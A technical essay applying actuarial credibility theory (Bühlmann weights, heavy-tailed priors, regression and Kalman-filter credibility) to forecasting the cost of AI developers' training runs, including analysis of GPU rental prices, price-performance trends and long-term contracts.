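Bühlmann remarked that nobody had yet tackled the problem of estimating the two variances from data. Actuaries have since developed standard methods, which *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* sets out. If every developer in the class has n runs, the estimates are:

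σ² = the average of the developers' own variances

τ² = the variance of the developers' averages − σ² ÷ n

The subtraction is necessary because the averages would differ by chance even if all developers had the same θ. Suppose five other developers have three runs each, with average deviations of 0.40, 0.15, 0.05, −0.25 and −0.35, and that the variance within each developer's runs averages 0.09. The five averages have a variance of 0.0925. Subtracting 0.09 ÷ 3 leaves 0.0625, so τ is 0.25, the value in the running example.

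The estimate of τ is fragile. Without the developer whose average is 0.40, τ falls to 0.16 and the forecast for the fourth run drops from $800 million to $690 million. If the five averages had been 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.15, their variance would have been only 0.01, and subtracting 0.03 would have given −0.02, which is impossible for a variance.

A negative estimate means that the averages differ by less than chance alone would normally produce, which is quite likely with so few developers. If the true σ is 0.3 and the true τ is 0.25, normally distributed data from five developers with three runs each will give a negative estimate about one time in seven. If the true τ is 0.125, this happens more than a third of the time. A common remedy is to set τ² to zero, but that makes Z zero too, so the forecast ignores the developer's record even though the data can't establish that developers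 are all alike.

The between-group variance can remain uncertain even with many groups. With 36 cities, Efron and Morris estimated a between-city variance of 0.0122, but they considered any value from 0.0040 to 0.0372 plausible, a ninefold range. The estimate also depends on the method. The textbook chapter *Credibility and Bonus-Malus* works an example with three groups of four observations and prints a between-group variance of 5.778 beside a credibility factor of 0.738, but these figures come from different methods. The subtraction method gives a variance of 5.778 and a factor of 0.825, while maximum likelihood gives a variance of 3.444 and a factor of 0.738.

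Developers with long records can dominate the class average. If one developer has 15 runs and another has three, a simple average over runs gives the first five times the influence. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* instead weights each member's average by its own credibility factor. With k at 1.44, the factors are 0.91 and 0.68, so the first developer has only about a third more influence. This makes sense when the prior is meant to describe developers, because 15 runs by one company are evidence about only one company.

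### When the between-developer variance is uncertain

Halving or doubling τ changes the forecast for the fourth run as follows, with σ still at 0.3.

| τ | k | Z | Central forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 5.76 | 0.34 | $630 million | $190 million to $2.1 billion |
| 0.25 | 1.44 | 0.68 | $800 million | $230 million to $2.8 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.89 | $930 million | $250 million to $3.4 billion |

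Varying τ fourfold changes the central forecast by less than half, from $630 million to $930 million. In all three cases, the interval extends a factor of 3.3 to 3.7 either side of the central forecast, because most of its width comes from σ. The bottom row is close to what Cottier and colleagues' data imply. If the standard deviation for a whole class is 0.6 and σ is 0.3, then τ is about 0.52. A forecaster who uses that broader class should therefore give the developer's record about 90 percent of the weight.

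The methods so far are forms of *empirical Bayes*, which estimates τ from the data and then treats the estimate as exact. A *hierarchical Bayesian model* instead gives τ a probability distribution, updates it with the data, and averages the forecasts over all values of τ, weighted by their updated probabilities.

A small version uses only the three values in the table. Suppose the forecaster initially considers them equally likely. Updating on the developer's own record and the first set of five developers, whose averages ranged from −0.35 to 0.40, changes the probabilities to 25 percent for 0.125, 56 percent for 0.25 and 19 percent for 0.5. The central forecast is then about $770 million, close to the $800 million from the single estimate.

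The second set of developers, which produced the negative variance estimate, shows the advantage of the hierarchical model. The model raises the probability of the smallest value to 72 percent but leaves 25 percent on 0.25 and 3 percent on 0.5, so the forecast is about $680 million. Setting τ² to zero would have ignored the developer's own record and given a forecast of $500 million.

The hierarchical model's weakness is that its forecast depends partly on the starting probabilities, and five developers provide too little data to override them. If the forecaster had ruled out 0.5 from the start, the forecast with the first set of developers would have been $740 million instead of $770 million. The difference is small here, but a forecaster should try several reasonable starting distributions and report how much the forecast changes.

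A full hierarchical model treats σ the same way, and this affects the interval more. The factor of 3.5 comes from setting σ to exactly 0.3. If 0.3 was estimated from five developers with three runs each, Student's t distribution raises the multiplier from 1.645 to about 1.81. The interval for the fourth run then extends from $200 million to $3.2 billion, a factor of about four either way.

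## Runs that do not fit and developers that change

The credibility formula makes two assumptions that often fail for training runs. It assumes that every run's distance from the developer's average is ordinary random variation, so it gives a freak run as much weight as a normal one. It also assumes that the average never changes, so it gives a run from three years ago as much weight as the latest.

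### A developer with one very cheap run

Suppose a developer has finished only one run, which cost a tenth of the reference trend, and the trend for its next run is $500 million. With σ still at 0.3 and τ at 0.25, Z for a single run is 0.41. The run's deviation is −1, so the forecast deviation is −0.41 and the next run's forecast cost is about $195 million.

If the developer does train at a tenth of the usual cost, the next run will cost about $50 million. If the first run was a fluke, the next will probably cost about $500 million. The formula's forecast falls between the two, at a figure that neither explanation supports. Under the formula's assumptions, a deviation this large in either direction has only about a one in a hundred chance, which suggests that one of the assumptions is wrong.

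O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review 50 years of work on conflicts between sources of information. Models built on normal distributions usually produce a compromise between the sources, even when it contradicts both. With a *heavy-tailed* distribution, which gives extreme values more probability than a normal one does, the estimate usually follows one source, and the other has less influence as the conflict grows.

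When a developer's run conflicts with the prior built from other developers' runs, the forecast gives less weight to whichever source has the heavy tail. A forecaster who uses a heavy-tailed prior accepts that a few developers differ enormously from the rest, so an unusual run is evidence that the developer is unusual too. If the error model has the heavy tail instead, the forecaster expects a few runs (or a few cost estimates) to be wildly unrepresentative, and the same run is only weak evidence about the developer.

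The table compares the two using the Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed choice, scaled so that its middle half covers the same range as the middle half of the normal distribution it replaces.

| Cost of the only run | Forecast if the developer repeats it | Basic formula | Heavy-tailed prior | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the trend | $250 million | $380 million | $380 million | $355 million |
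| A tenth of the trend | $50 million | $195 million | $89 million | $355 million |
| A hundredth of the trend | $5 million | $76 million | $6 million | $430 million |

The choice hardly matters for a run at half the trend, but the two heavy-tailed forecasts differ by a factor of four for a run at a tenth of it. With heavy-tailed errors, the run at a tenth of the trend moves the forecast no further than the run at half does, and the run at a hundredth moves it less than either.

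Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, tested heavy-tailed priors on Efron and Morris's 18 baseball players. A Cauchy prior raised the prediction for Roberto Clemente from .290 to .314, closer to his actual .346, and cut the total squared error by 5 percent. But the same prior also gave more weight to bad starts. Thurman Munson began the season at .178 and hit .316 afterwards, and his prediction fell from .245 to .238. The overall gain was small and comes from one much-used data set.

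A single deviation can't show which of the two models is right, so a forecaster has to choose between them by asking why the run was cheap. Andrade and Omey (2012), in *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes*, describe the usual practice as choosing the tails so that the estimate follows the more credible source. If the cost comes from a press report of uncertain scope, the error model should have the heavy tail. If the developer disclosed its chip-hours, as DeepSeek did for its $5.6 million V3 run, a measurement error is much less likely and a heavy-tailed prior is more reasonable. The case for that prior is stronger still if the low cost has a cause that will probably last, such as a small budget or an unusually efficient design.

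A second run makes the forecast much better. If it also cost a tenth of what the trend predicts, the forecast with heavy-tailed errors would fall from $355 million to about $210 million, because two flukes of the same size and direction are unlikely.

The choice also affects the interval for the next run's true cost. If actual costs have heavy-tailed variation, the interval must be wider because the next run could also be an outlier. If only outsiders' estimates have heavy-tailed errors, the interval should allow only for ordinary run-to-run variation.

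### Heavy tails in IT projects

There are too few training runs to measure the shape of their tails. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) provides the nearest large body of evidence. It covers 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014, about half from US government agencies and half from firms. The ratio of actual to estimated cost could be calculated for 4,677 of them.

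The median ratio of actual to budgeted cost was 1.0, so the typical project came in on budget. The mean was 1.8 because a few projects ran far over. The worst was a small workflow project budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

Beyond a ratio of 2, the overruns fit a *power law*, in which the chance of exceeding a given ratio falls by the same factor each time the ratio doubles. The article puts 26.5 percent of projects in this tail, but Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2023), in *Author's clarification*, explain that this is a share of the 1,870 projects that overran at all. As a share of all 4,677, the 495 projects in the tail make up 10.6 percent. The fitted curve is therefore roughly:

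chance that cost ÷ estimate exceeds x = 0.106 × (x ÷ 2)^−1.3, for x above 2

By this curve, about 1.3 percent of projects cost more than ten times their estimate, but the real share was higher because the data lie above the curve for the largest overruns.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues also tested a lognormal distribution, which the credibility model assumes when it treats the logarithm of cost as normal. They rejected it, while the power law passed the same tests. For the hypothetical developer with three runs, the credibility model gives an 18 percent chance that the fourth run costs more than twice the central forecast of $800 million, a higher chance than the IT record suggests. But it gives only a 0.13 percent chance that the run costs more than ten times the central forecast, a tenth of what the IT curve implies.

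The sample probably understates the problem. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached agreed to share data, and firms that track their costs closely may control them better. The sample also contains no abandoned projects.

The tail is better established than its cause. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that it arises because a fault in one component spreads to others that depend on it. They simulated 5,000 projects with 300 components each, where one component overran and passed the overrun to everything connected to it. The results fit a power law, but the researchers had included two components with very many connections and had let the first overrun reach 280 times the planned cost, the largest ratio in their data. The simulation makes the mechanism plausible but does not show that it operated in the real projects.

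Forecasters of training runs can use this work as a warning about very expensive runs, but they probably can't use its exponent of 1.3. The overruns are measured against each project's own budget, not a trend, and half the projects had budgets below about $700,000. A developer's total spending on computing also caps the cost of a training run, even if the power law implies a higher cost, while a badly managed software project has no such cap. The power law describes only overruns, so it doesn't apply to the developer with one very cheap run.

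The shape of the tail still helps in choosing an error model. A power law in dollars becomes an exponential tail in logarithms, which is heavier than a normal tail but much lighter than a Cauchy one. With an exponential tail, a run's influence on the forecast levels off as the run becomes more extreme, but doesn't shrink. If run-to-run errors had the IT exponent, one expensive run could raise the forecast deviation by at most τ² × 1.3 × ln 10, or 0.19. This would keep the forecast below about $770 million when the trend is $500 million.

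### Weighting a developer's own growth rate

The second assumption, that a developer's average stays fixed, fails whenever the developer's spending grows faster or more slowly than everyone else's. If the hypothetical developer's three runs were reordered to cost 1, 2 and then 4 times the trend, the basic formula would still forecast about $800 million, because it uses only the average. It would give the same forecast for a developer whose runs cost 4, 2 and then 1 times the trend, although most people would expect the two developers to spend quite different amounts next time.

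Insurers had the same problem with inflation in the 1970s. Hachemeister (1975), in *Credibility for Regression Models with Application to Trend*, used data on the average cost of injury claims from car accidents in five US states over 12 quarters. The level of costs and their rate of increase differed between states, and small states had noisy data. Hachemeister extended Bühlmann's method to give a credibility weight to each state's whole trend line, so that both its level and its slope move towards the national values.

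In the smallest state, claims were rising by about $28 a quarter, compared with $43 nationally. The credibility-weighted slope should have been between the two, but it was $11. Hachemeister called this a "distressing aspect" of the results.

Bühlmann and Gisler (1997), in *Credibility in the Regression Case Revisited*, traced this to the date at which the model measures the level. Hachemeister's model measured it at time zero, at the edge of the data. There, an error in the slope produces an error in the level, because a line that is too steep has to start too low to pass through the same points. Correcting one error therefore disturbs the other. In one of their examples, the group's line rose by 10 per period and the customer's by 7. The model was set up to give almost full weight to the customer's slope, yet it estimated a slope of 0.3. Their remedy is to measure the level at the middle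 of the data, where the two errors are independent. With that change, and the assumption that level and slope are unrelated across the group, the estimated slope in the same example was 7.0.

The effect on a training-cost forecast can be large. For the developer at 1, 2 and 4 times the trend, the deviations are 0, 0.3 and 0.6, so its costs grow by an extra 0.3 a year, or 4.8-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold. Simply extending that line puts the fourth run at 0.9, or $4 billion. Three annual runs measure a slope with a variance of σ² ÷ 2, or 0.045. If developers' slopes differ with a standard deviation of 0.1 (an assumption, since nobody has measured it), the credibility factor for the slope is:

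0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.045) = 0.18

The slope shrinks from 0.3 to 0.055. The level at the middle run shrinks from 0.3 to 0.20, as before. The fourth run comes two years after the middle one, so its forecast deviation is 0.20 + 2 × 0.055, or 0.31, which gives a forecast cost of about $1.0 billion. For the developer whose runs cost 4, 2 and 1 times the trend, the same steps give $620 million.

The weight of 0.68 is correct only for the level at the middle. If the forecaster uses the same data and the same two weights, 0.68 and 0.18, but measures the level at the first run, the forecast drops from $1.0 billion to $730 million. Measuring the level at the third run raises the forecast to $1.4 billion.

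Hachemeister's own remedy was to shrink only each state's slope and leave its level unchanged. That works for a state with thousands of claims, because the insurer knows its level well. For a developer with three runs, the remedy would leave a noisy average unshrunk and raise the forecast to $1.3 billion.

Customers with different histories have different midpoints, which also complicates Bühlmann and Gisler's remedy. Bühlmann and Gisler use the midpoint of the whole group, which in Hachemeister's data was within 0.17 of a quarter of each state's own. The group midpoint would be a worse approximation for developers that started years apart.

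### Letting a developer's average drift

Regression credibility assumes that a developer's average changes at a constant rate. It's often more realistic to assume that the average shifts by unpredictable amounts as the developer's funding or strategy changes. Actuaries call this *evolutionary credibility*.

Jones and Gerber (1975), in *Credibility Formulas of the Updating Type*, worked out when an insurer can calculate each new premium from just the previous premium and the last year's claims. In one model that meets their conditions, the customer's true risk changes each year by a random amount that averages zero and is independent of the changes in other years.

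For training runs, let q be the *drift variance*, the variance of the step that θ takes between one run and the next. Let mₙ be the forecast deviation for run n, dₙ the deviation that the run turns out to have, and Uₙ the variance of the forecaster's uncertainty about θ just before the run. The calculation starts from the reference prior, with m₁ = 0 and U₁ = τ², and repeats three steps after each run:

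Zₙ = Uₙ ÷ (Uₙ + σ²)

mₙ₊₁ = mₙ + Zₙ × (dₙ − mₙ)

Uₙ₊₁ = (1 − Zₙ) × Uₙ + q

The first line sets how much weight to give the new run. The second moves the forecast part of the way towards that run. The third reduces the uncertainty to account for the run, then adds q because θ may change before the next one. If q is zero, the three lines reproduce the basic formula exactly.

Engineers call this procedure the *Kalman filter*, a method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. Zehnwirth and de Jong showed in *Credibility Theory and the Kalman Filter* (1983) that several well-known credibility models are special cases of it. The filter also gives the variance of each forecast's error, Uₙ₊₁ + σ², which the forecaster needs for the interval. When all the distributions are normal, Jones and Gerber's formula is the exact Bayesian answer.

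With a drift variance of 0.04, a developer's average typically shifts by a factor of about 1.6 between runs. The table shows the filter applied with this variance to both orders of the running example.

| After run | Uₙ | Zₙ | Next forecast deviation, runs at 1, 2, 4 | Next forecast deviation, runs at 4, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.063 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.077 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
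| Third | 0.081 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The forecast for the fourth run is about $1.1 billion if the developer's costs have been rising away from the trend and about $700 million if they have been falling back towards it. The forecast is about $970 million for the original order of 1, 4 and 2.

The filter separates these cases because it gives older runs less weight. The third run gets 0.48 of the weight, the second 0.24 and the first 0.12, which leaves 0.17 for the reference prior. In the basic formula, each run gets 0.23 and the prior gets 0.32.

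Drift also limits how much a developer can learn from a long record. Jones and Gerber proved that, with any drift, Z settles at a constant value. Here that value is 0.48, and Z has almost reached it after three runs. From then on, each new run only replaces information that has gone out of date. The 90% interval for the fourth run extends a factor of 4.8 either way, from $240 million to $5.5 billion in the climbing case, and it would be just as wide after 30 runs. With no drift, the factor was 3.5 after three runs and would approach 3.1 with more runs.

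Jones and Gerber also liked constant weights for a reason that doesn't apply to forecasting training costs. With a constant Z, later premiums eventually recover the full cost of every claim, which keeps the insurer's finances steady. In their simulation of 100 periods, the insurer's accumulated losses were steadier with a Z of 0.2 than with a Z of 0.1 or a fixed premium, even though the claims had no drift and a fixed premium was statistically correct. A forecaster collects no premiums and should give recent runs extra weight only if that makes the forecast more accurate.

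If every developer drifts by random steps, the differences between developers keep growing. The standard deviation of their averages would grow from 0.25 at the first run to 0.43 by the fourth. This does little harm over a few runs, but for longer forecasts the model should pull θ back towards the class average, for example by multiplying it by 0.9 before each step.

For the climbing developer's fourth run, the filter forecasts $1.1 billion and the regression forecasts $1.0 billion. The forecasts differ more for later runs, because the filter holds the developer at its current multiple of the trend, while the regression extends the climb. Ledolter, Klugman and Lee, in *Credibility Models with Time-Varying Trend Components*, combine the two ideas in a car insurance example by letting the trend change over time. Their model requires estimating even more variances.

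### What three runs can reveal about drift

A short record provides very little evidence of whether a developer is changing. Three random draws from a fixed distribution come out in ascending order one time in six, so a developer whose runs cost 1, 2 and 4 times the trend may not be changing. Under the normal model, this record is only 1.3 times as likely with a drift variance of 0.04 as with none. A record of 4, 2 and 1 times the trend is 0.78 times as likely, which is slight evidence against drift.

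A forecaster who started with even odds on the two models would therefore end up giving drift a 57 percent probability in the climbing case and 44 percent in the falling one. Averaging the two models' forecasts with those weights gives about $980 million and $750 million, respectively. That seems a better use of three runs than picking one model.

Pooling other developers' records helps only a little in estimating drift. Drift makes a developer's first and third runs differ by more than neighbouring runs do, but only slightly when σ is 0.3. A forecaster would need roughly 300 developers with three runs each to distinguish a drift variance of 0.04 from zero at two standard errors. Insurers have far more data, but *Application of Credibility Theory to Group Life Pricing* (Tschupp, 2011) reports the same problem for them. Evolutionary models describe their business more realistically, but they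 need more data and their parameters are harder to estimate.

The drift variance is therefore a judgement, so the forecaster should try several values. Cutting it to 0.01 lowers the climbing developer's forecast to about $910 million, and raising it to 0.16 increases the forecast to $1.5 billion.

News about the developer is often a better guide than its past costs. The value of q can vary between steps, so a forecaster who knows that the developer raised a great deal of money between its second and third runs can use a larger value for that step. If that value is 0.25, the filter gives almost no weight to the two earlier runs, and the climbing developer's forecast rises to about $1.5 billion.

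Outliers and drift are hardest to tell apart in the most recent run. Suppose a developer's first two runs cost twice the trend and its third cost a tenth of the trend. A forecaster who dismisses the third run as a fluke gets about $750 million for the fourth. The basic formula gives $410 million, and the filter, which gives the latest run the most weight, gives $210 million. Kremer (1994) adapted the Kalman filter to credibility in a form that resists outliers. The forecast from such a filter would move less in response to the third run, but it would also adjust more slowly if the developer really had changed how it trains. The next run would help settle the question, but the forecaster needs an answer before that run starts, and so has to rely on what is known about why the third run was so cheap.

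## When hardware prices change

A run can also look cheap or expensive because of what chips cost when the developer trained it. Its cost is an amount of computing multiplied by a price:

cost = computing used × price per unit of computing

*Price-performance* is the computing a buyer gets per dollar, so it rises as that price falls. If growth means the factor by which something multiplies in a year, then:

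growth in cost = growth in computing ÷ growth in price-performance

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that frontier training compute grows 5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Dividing the first by the second gives 3.4, close to the dashboard's estimate that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. This is only a rough check, because the compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip trend in 2023.

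Anyone who extends the trend in past dollar costs assumes that chips will keep getting cheaper at the same rate. If price-performance did not improve for a year and developers kept to their plans, costs would grow fivefold instead of 3.4-fold.

### Grok 4 at $2 and at $3 an hour

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, at a cost of $490 million, or about $2 per H100-hour. At $3 per H100-hour, the same run would cost $738 million.

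Epoch AI assumed a 90% range of $1.90 to $2.20 for the rental price, which changes the cost only from about $467 million to $541 million. The number of chip-hours is much less certain. Epoch AI inferred it from what was known about Grok 3 and from xAI's public statements, which it calls "often vague".

A second calculation, based on depreciation and electricity, also came to $490 million. Both methods use the same estimate of hours, so their agreement supports only the hourly price. The match is still a little surprising, because Cottier and colleagues found that rental-equivalent costs were about twice amortized costs on average. Rental prices had fallen sharply by 2025, which probably explains part of the difference from their finding.

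### Rental and purchase prices since 2023

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis surveys buyers and sellers about the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract. The table takes the middle half of the prices in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* and uses the midpoint to calculate the cost of the earlier example, a 10²⁶ FLOP run that needs about 70 million H100-hours.

| Date | One-year contract, per H100-hour | Cost of 70 million hours |
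|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $214 million |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | $196 million |
| First quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $137 million |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $119 million |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $168 million |

The same run cost 1.8 times as much in early 2023 as in October 2025. On the logarithmic scale, that difference is 0.25, as large as the standard deviation assumed earlier for lasting differences between developers.

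SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes the rebound partly to demand, especially from AI agents and image and video generation, and partly to a shortage of memory chips. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the increase in their component costs, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters. The memory shortage therefore raised rents even on H100s installed years before. Demand rose in the same months, so the price series can't show how much each cause contributed.

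Posted prices did not reflect most of this change. SemiAnalysis also publishes a composite index that gives extra weight to the largest cloud companies. The index fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.84 in October 2025. It was $2.80 in March 2026, although one-year contract prices had risen by 38 percent in those five months. Providers seldom change their hourly rental prices, and they had sold out instead of raising them.

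The gap between measures of H100 rental prices was still large in the autumn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares that transaction price with a median advertised price of $3.53. For a run of 400 million H100-hours, using the advertised price instead of the transaction price raises the forecast by more than $300 million.

Some indexes also change because the chips in them change. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median posted price for the newest chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. But the newest group includes Nvidia's B300, which was not on sale in October 2024, so the larger increase partly reflects better hardware.

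Comparing a chip's price with its own earlier price avoids that problem. According to TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese news item based on data from Silicon Data, the price of renting Nvidia's newer B200 without a long contract rose 28 percent between May and November 2026. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, from late November, describes a sudden surplus that emerged in the preceding weeks. Prices could have risen for most of the half-year and started to fall near the end, so a forecaster in December 2026 should allow for movement in either direction.

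Purchase prices moved less, at least until 2025. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. TrendForce, a market research firm, covered a report quoting a source who said that a system of H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory) bought in China for 2.45 million yuan in February 2025 was worth 3 million yuan after more than a year of use. A 22 percent gain is unusual for a used server, though this is one system in a market restricted by export controls.

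### The trend in price-performance

A forecast can't rely on the price of one chip, because the next run may use a newer one. Epoch AI divided the total computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the amount buyers spent on them. By this measure, performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66 percent.

Performance per dollar grew 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100 percent a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. The average dollar bought 23 percent more performance in 2024 than in 2023, and 91 percent more in 2025 than in 2024. A forecast one year ahead therefore depends on whether a new generation arrives in time for the run, and the 49 percent average may fit neither case.

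The series also ends in December 2025, before the sharpest rise in memory prices. It covers accelerators but not the servers around them, where much of the expensive memory goes, and it rarely lists more than one price per chip, so it would not show a later increase. It measures performance as the peak speed on the specification sheet. It prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes them look cheaper than they would to an outside buyer. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, and Nvidia's GB300 delivers 2.3 times. A developer's price per unit of computing therefore depends heavily on whose chips it uses.

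### Restating old runs at current prices

Insurers adjust old records before they use them. An insurer that has raised its rates by 10 percent counts $1 million of earlier premiums as $1.1 million, as though customers had paid today's rates. It also adjusts claims, so if repairs cost 20 percent more than they did three years ago, it counts a $5,000 repair from that year as $6,000. The actuary can then compare the years without mistaking inflation for a change in the customer's risk.

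For training runs, the equivalent is to convert every past cost into an amount of computing. BLOOM's 1.16 million A100-hours amount to about 370,000 H100-hours, because an A100's peak speed is a little under a third of an H100's. With the same utilization and at the April 2026 contract price of about $2.40 per H100-hour, that computing would cost $0.9 million, compared with its original rental-equivalent cost of $2.0 million.

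The forecaster makes this conversion for both the reference class and the developer, then fits the trend, calculates the deviations and applies the credibility weight in H100-hours or FLOP. If a source gives only dollars, the forecaster has to divide by the price its author used. Dividing DeepSeek's figure for V3 by today's rate, rather than the $2 per GPU-hour it assumed, would give the wrong number of hours.

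Suppose the trend predicts 250 million H100-hours for the hypothetical developer's fourth run, and the developer's three earlier runs used 1, 4 and 2 times as much computing as the trend predicted. The average deviation is still 0.3 and Z is still 0.68, so the forecast is 1.6 times the trend, or 400 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, the run costs $800 million, as before. At $3, it costs $1.2 billion, and the credibility calculation stays the same.

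Even if all developers paid the same price on a given date, that price would cancel out of the deviations only if the trend followed every movement in price. A straight line through dollar costs can't follow a two-year fall and a sharp rebound, so runs from when prices were high appear above the line and runs from when they were low appear below it.

A good objection to the whole procedure is that some developers may choose a budget first and buy whatever computing it covers. Their spending would then be steadier than their computing, and restating old runs would add noise. A forecaster can fit trends in both spending and computing to the reference class and see which has less scatter, though errors in the estimates may hide the difference.

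### Adding the uncertainty in price

Taking logarithms turns computing times price into a sum, and the variance of a sum is:

variance of log cost = variance of log computing + variance of log price + 2 × covariance

*Covariance* measures whether two quantities move together. It is positive if the amount of computing tends to be high when the price is high, negative if it tends to be high when the price is low, and zero if there is neither pattern.

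The forecast for the fourth run had a variance of 0.110, which now applies to the amount of computing. A standard deviation of 0.1 is reasonable for the price a year ahead, and gives a 90% interval of about $1.37 to $2.92 around a forecast of $2. Annual changes of that size have happened. The midpoint price for one-year H100 contracts fell 30 percent between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, and rose 23 percent from the second quarter of 2025 to April 2026.

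The price then adds a variance of 0.01. With no covariance, the total variance is 0.120 and the interval extends a factor of 3.7 either way, compared with 3.5 for computing alone. Most of the uncertainty is about how large a run the developer will choose. A σ measured from dollar costs already includes some price variation, so adding the full 0.01 to its variance would count some of that variation twice.

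Developers may buy more chips when prices fall, which makes the covariance between price and computing negative. If computing rises in proportion as the price falls, the covariance is −0.01, and a change in price doesn't affect the expected bill. The covariance can also be positive, because when demand for AI surges, developers may plan larger runs while competition for chips raises the price.

| Link between price and computing | Covariance | 90% interval around $800 million |
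|---|---|---|
| Computing falls in proportion as price rises | −0.01 | $240 million to $2.7 billion |
| No link | 0 | $215 million to $3.0 billion |
| Computing rises in proportion with price | +0.01 | $195 million to $3.3 billion |

There is little evidence on the sign. SemiAnalysis calls the demand behind the 2026 price rise "relatively inelastic (for now)", meaning that buyers hardly cut back when prices rise. It argues that AI tools return many times what they cost, so rents could rise much further before customers stopped buying. SemiAnalysis also helps to arrange rentals, and its argument is about customers who use models. It may not hold for the size of training runs. Zero is a sensible starting value, with the other two rows as checks.

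### Memory scarcity and the cost of a run in 2030

Small differences in how fast computing gets cheaper compound into large differences in cost over several years. In *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (July 2026), Matsuoka starts from a frontier run costing $1.5 billion in 2026 and assumes that the computing used in frontier runs grows 2.5-fold a year. In the base scenario, memory prices return to normal from 2028 and the cost per FLOP falls by 25 percent a year. In the other scenario, the shortage lasts until 2030 and the cost per FLOP falls by only 10 percent a year, because memory makes up 40 to 50 percent of the cost of an accelerator's components.

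Over four years, the compounding is:

$1.5 billion × (2.5 × 0.75)⁴ = $18.5 billion

$1.5 billion × (2.5 × 0.90)⁴ = $38.4 billion

These match the $18 billion and $38 billion in the paper, so its arithmetic is right. But the inputs are assumptions, and the result is most sensitive to the growth in computing. If computing grew threefold a year instead of 2.5-fold, the base scenario would also reach $38.4 billion, even without a lasting shortage. At twofold growth, it would reach $7.6 billion.

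Even in the base scenario, Epoch AI's trend of fivefold growth in computing would lead to a run costing nearly $300 billion, which suggests that the trend can't continue to 2030 at these prices. Both scenarios assume that hardware improves more slowly than it has recently. Performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year, which cuts the cost of computing by a third each year. At that rate, the 2030 run would cost about $12 billion.

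The starting point is plausible, since it lies within the range that Cottier and colleagues' trend gave for the most expensive run at the start of 2027. The gap between the scenarios is harder to justify. Matsuoka assumes that a new accelerator in 2029 will cost $64,000 in the base scenario and $86,000 in the shortage, or 34 percent more. But after three years, the two scenarios' rates of decline would make computing 73 percent more expensive in the shortage. Owners might keep older, less efficient chips for longer, which could explain some of the remaining difference, but the training forecast doesn't model this.

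It also assumes that developers increase their computing at the same rate regardless of cost, which amounts to a covariance of zero. If they instead kept their spending on the base scenario's path, the 2030 cost would stay at $18.5 billion and the shortage would reduce the computing by about half.

### Long contracts and owned chips

Changes in market prices affect a developer's own bills slowly. According to SemiAnalysis, AI labs dominate the market for contracts of four to five years, which fix the price of very large clusters in advance. Anthropic's commitments run for up to 20 years. The prices of new contracts also change less when the contracts are longer. The B200's price without a long contract rose 28 percent between May and November 2026, while TMTPost reports increases of 22 percent for 12-month contracts and 14 percent for 24-month contracts.

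A developer's actual price is an average:

average price = share under contract × contract price + remaining share × market price

Suppose the hypothetical developer has contracts at $2 per hour for 80 percent of its 400 million H100-hours when the market price rises to $3. It pays an average of $2.20 per hour, so the run costs $880 million instead of the $1.2 billion it would cost at the market price. If the contracts last four years and a quarter of them expire each year, the developer's average price takes four years to reach a new market price, whether the market has risen or fallen.

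Growth shortens the delay. If the developer expands its capacity 2.5-fold in a year and rents all the new capacity at $3, the old contracts cover only 40 percent of the total and the average price is $2.60, even if none of the old contracts has expired.

Owning chips delays the effect further, since the developer has already paid for them. xAI trained Grok 4 on its own Colossus cluster, so a rental price of $3 would not have changed its bills, but it would have raised the opportunity cost of using the chips itself. Matsuoka notes that by mid-2026 xAI had leased the first Colossus site to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month. Amortized cost can also be inaccurate in such a market, because Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rate is far too high for chips that are gaining value, like those in the Chinese H200 system.

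The forecaster should therefore use the average contract price for a cash budget and the market price for rental-equivalent cost. Outsiders seldom know the contract price, and the range is wide. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter's analysis of company disclosures, finds that cloud companies earn about $40 million a year per megawatt of capacity on contracts of three to six months, but from $9.7 million to almost twice that, $18.7 million, on five-year contracts. The contracts may cover different chips and services, so their length may not explain the whole gap.

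## When training algorithms change

Like cheaper chips, better training methods let a developer get more capability per dollar. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little computing a developer needs to reach a given capability. After a sixfold gain, a developer can train an equally capable model with one sixth of the FLOP.

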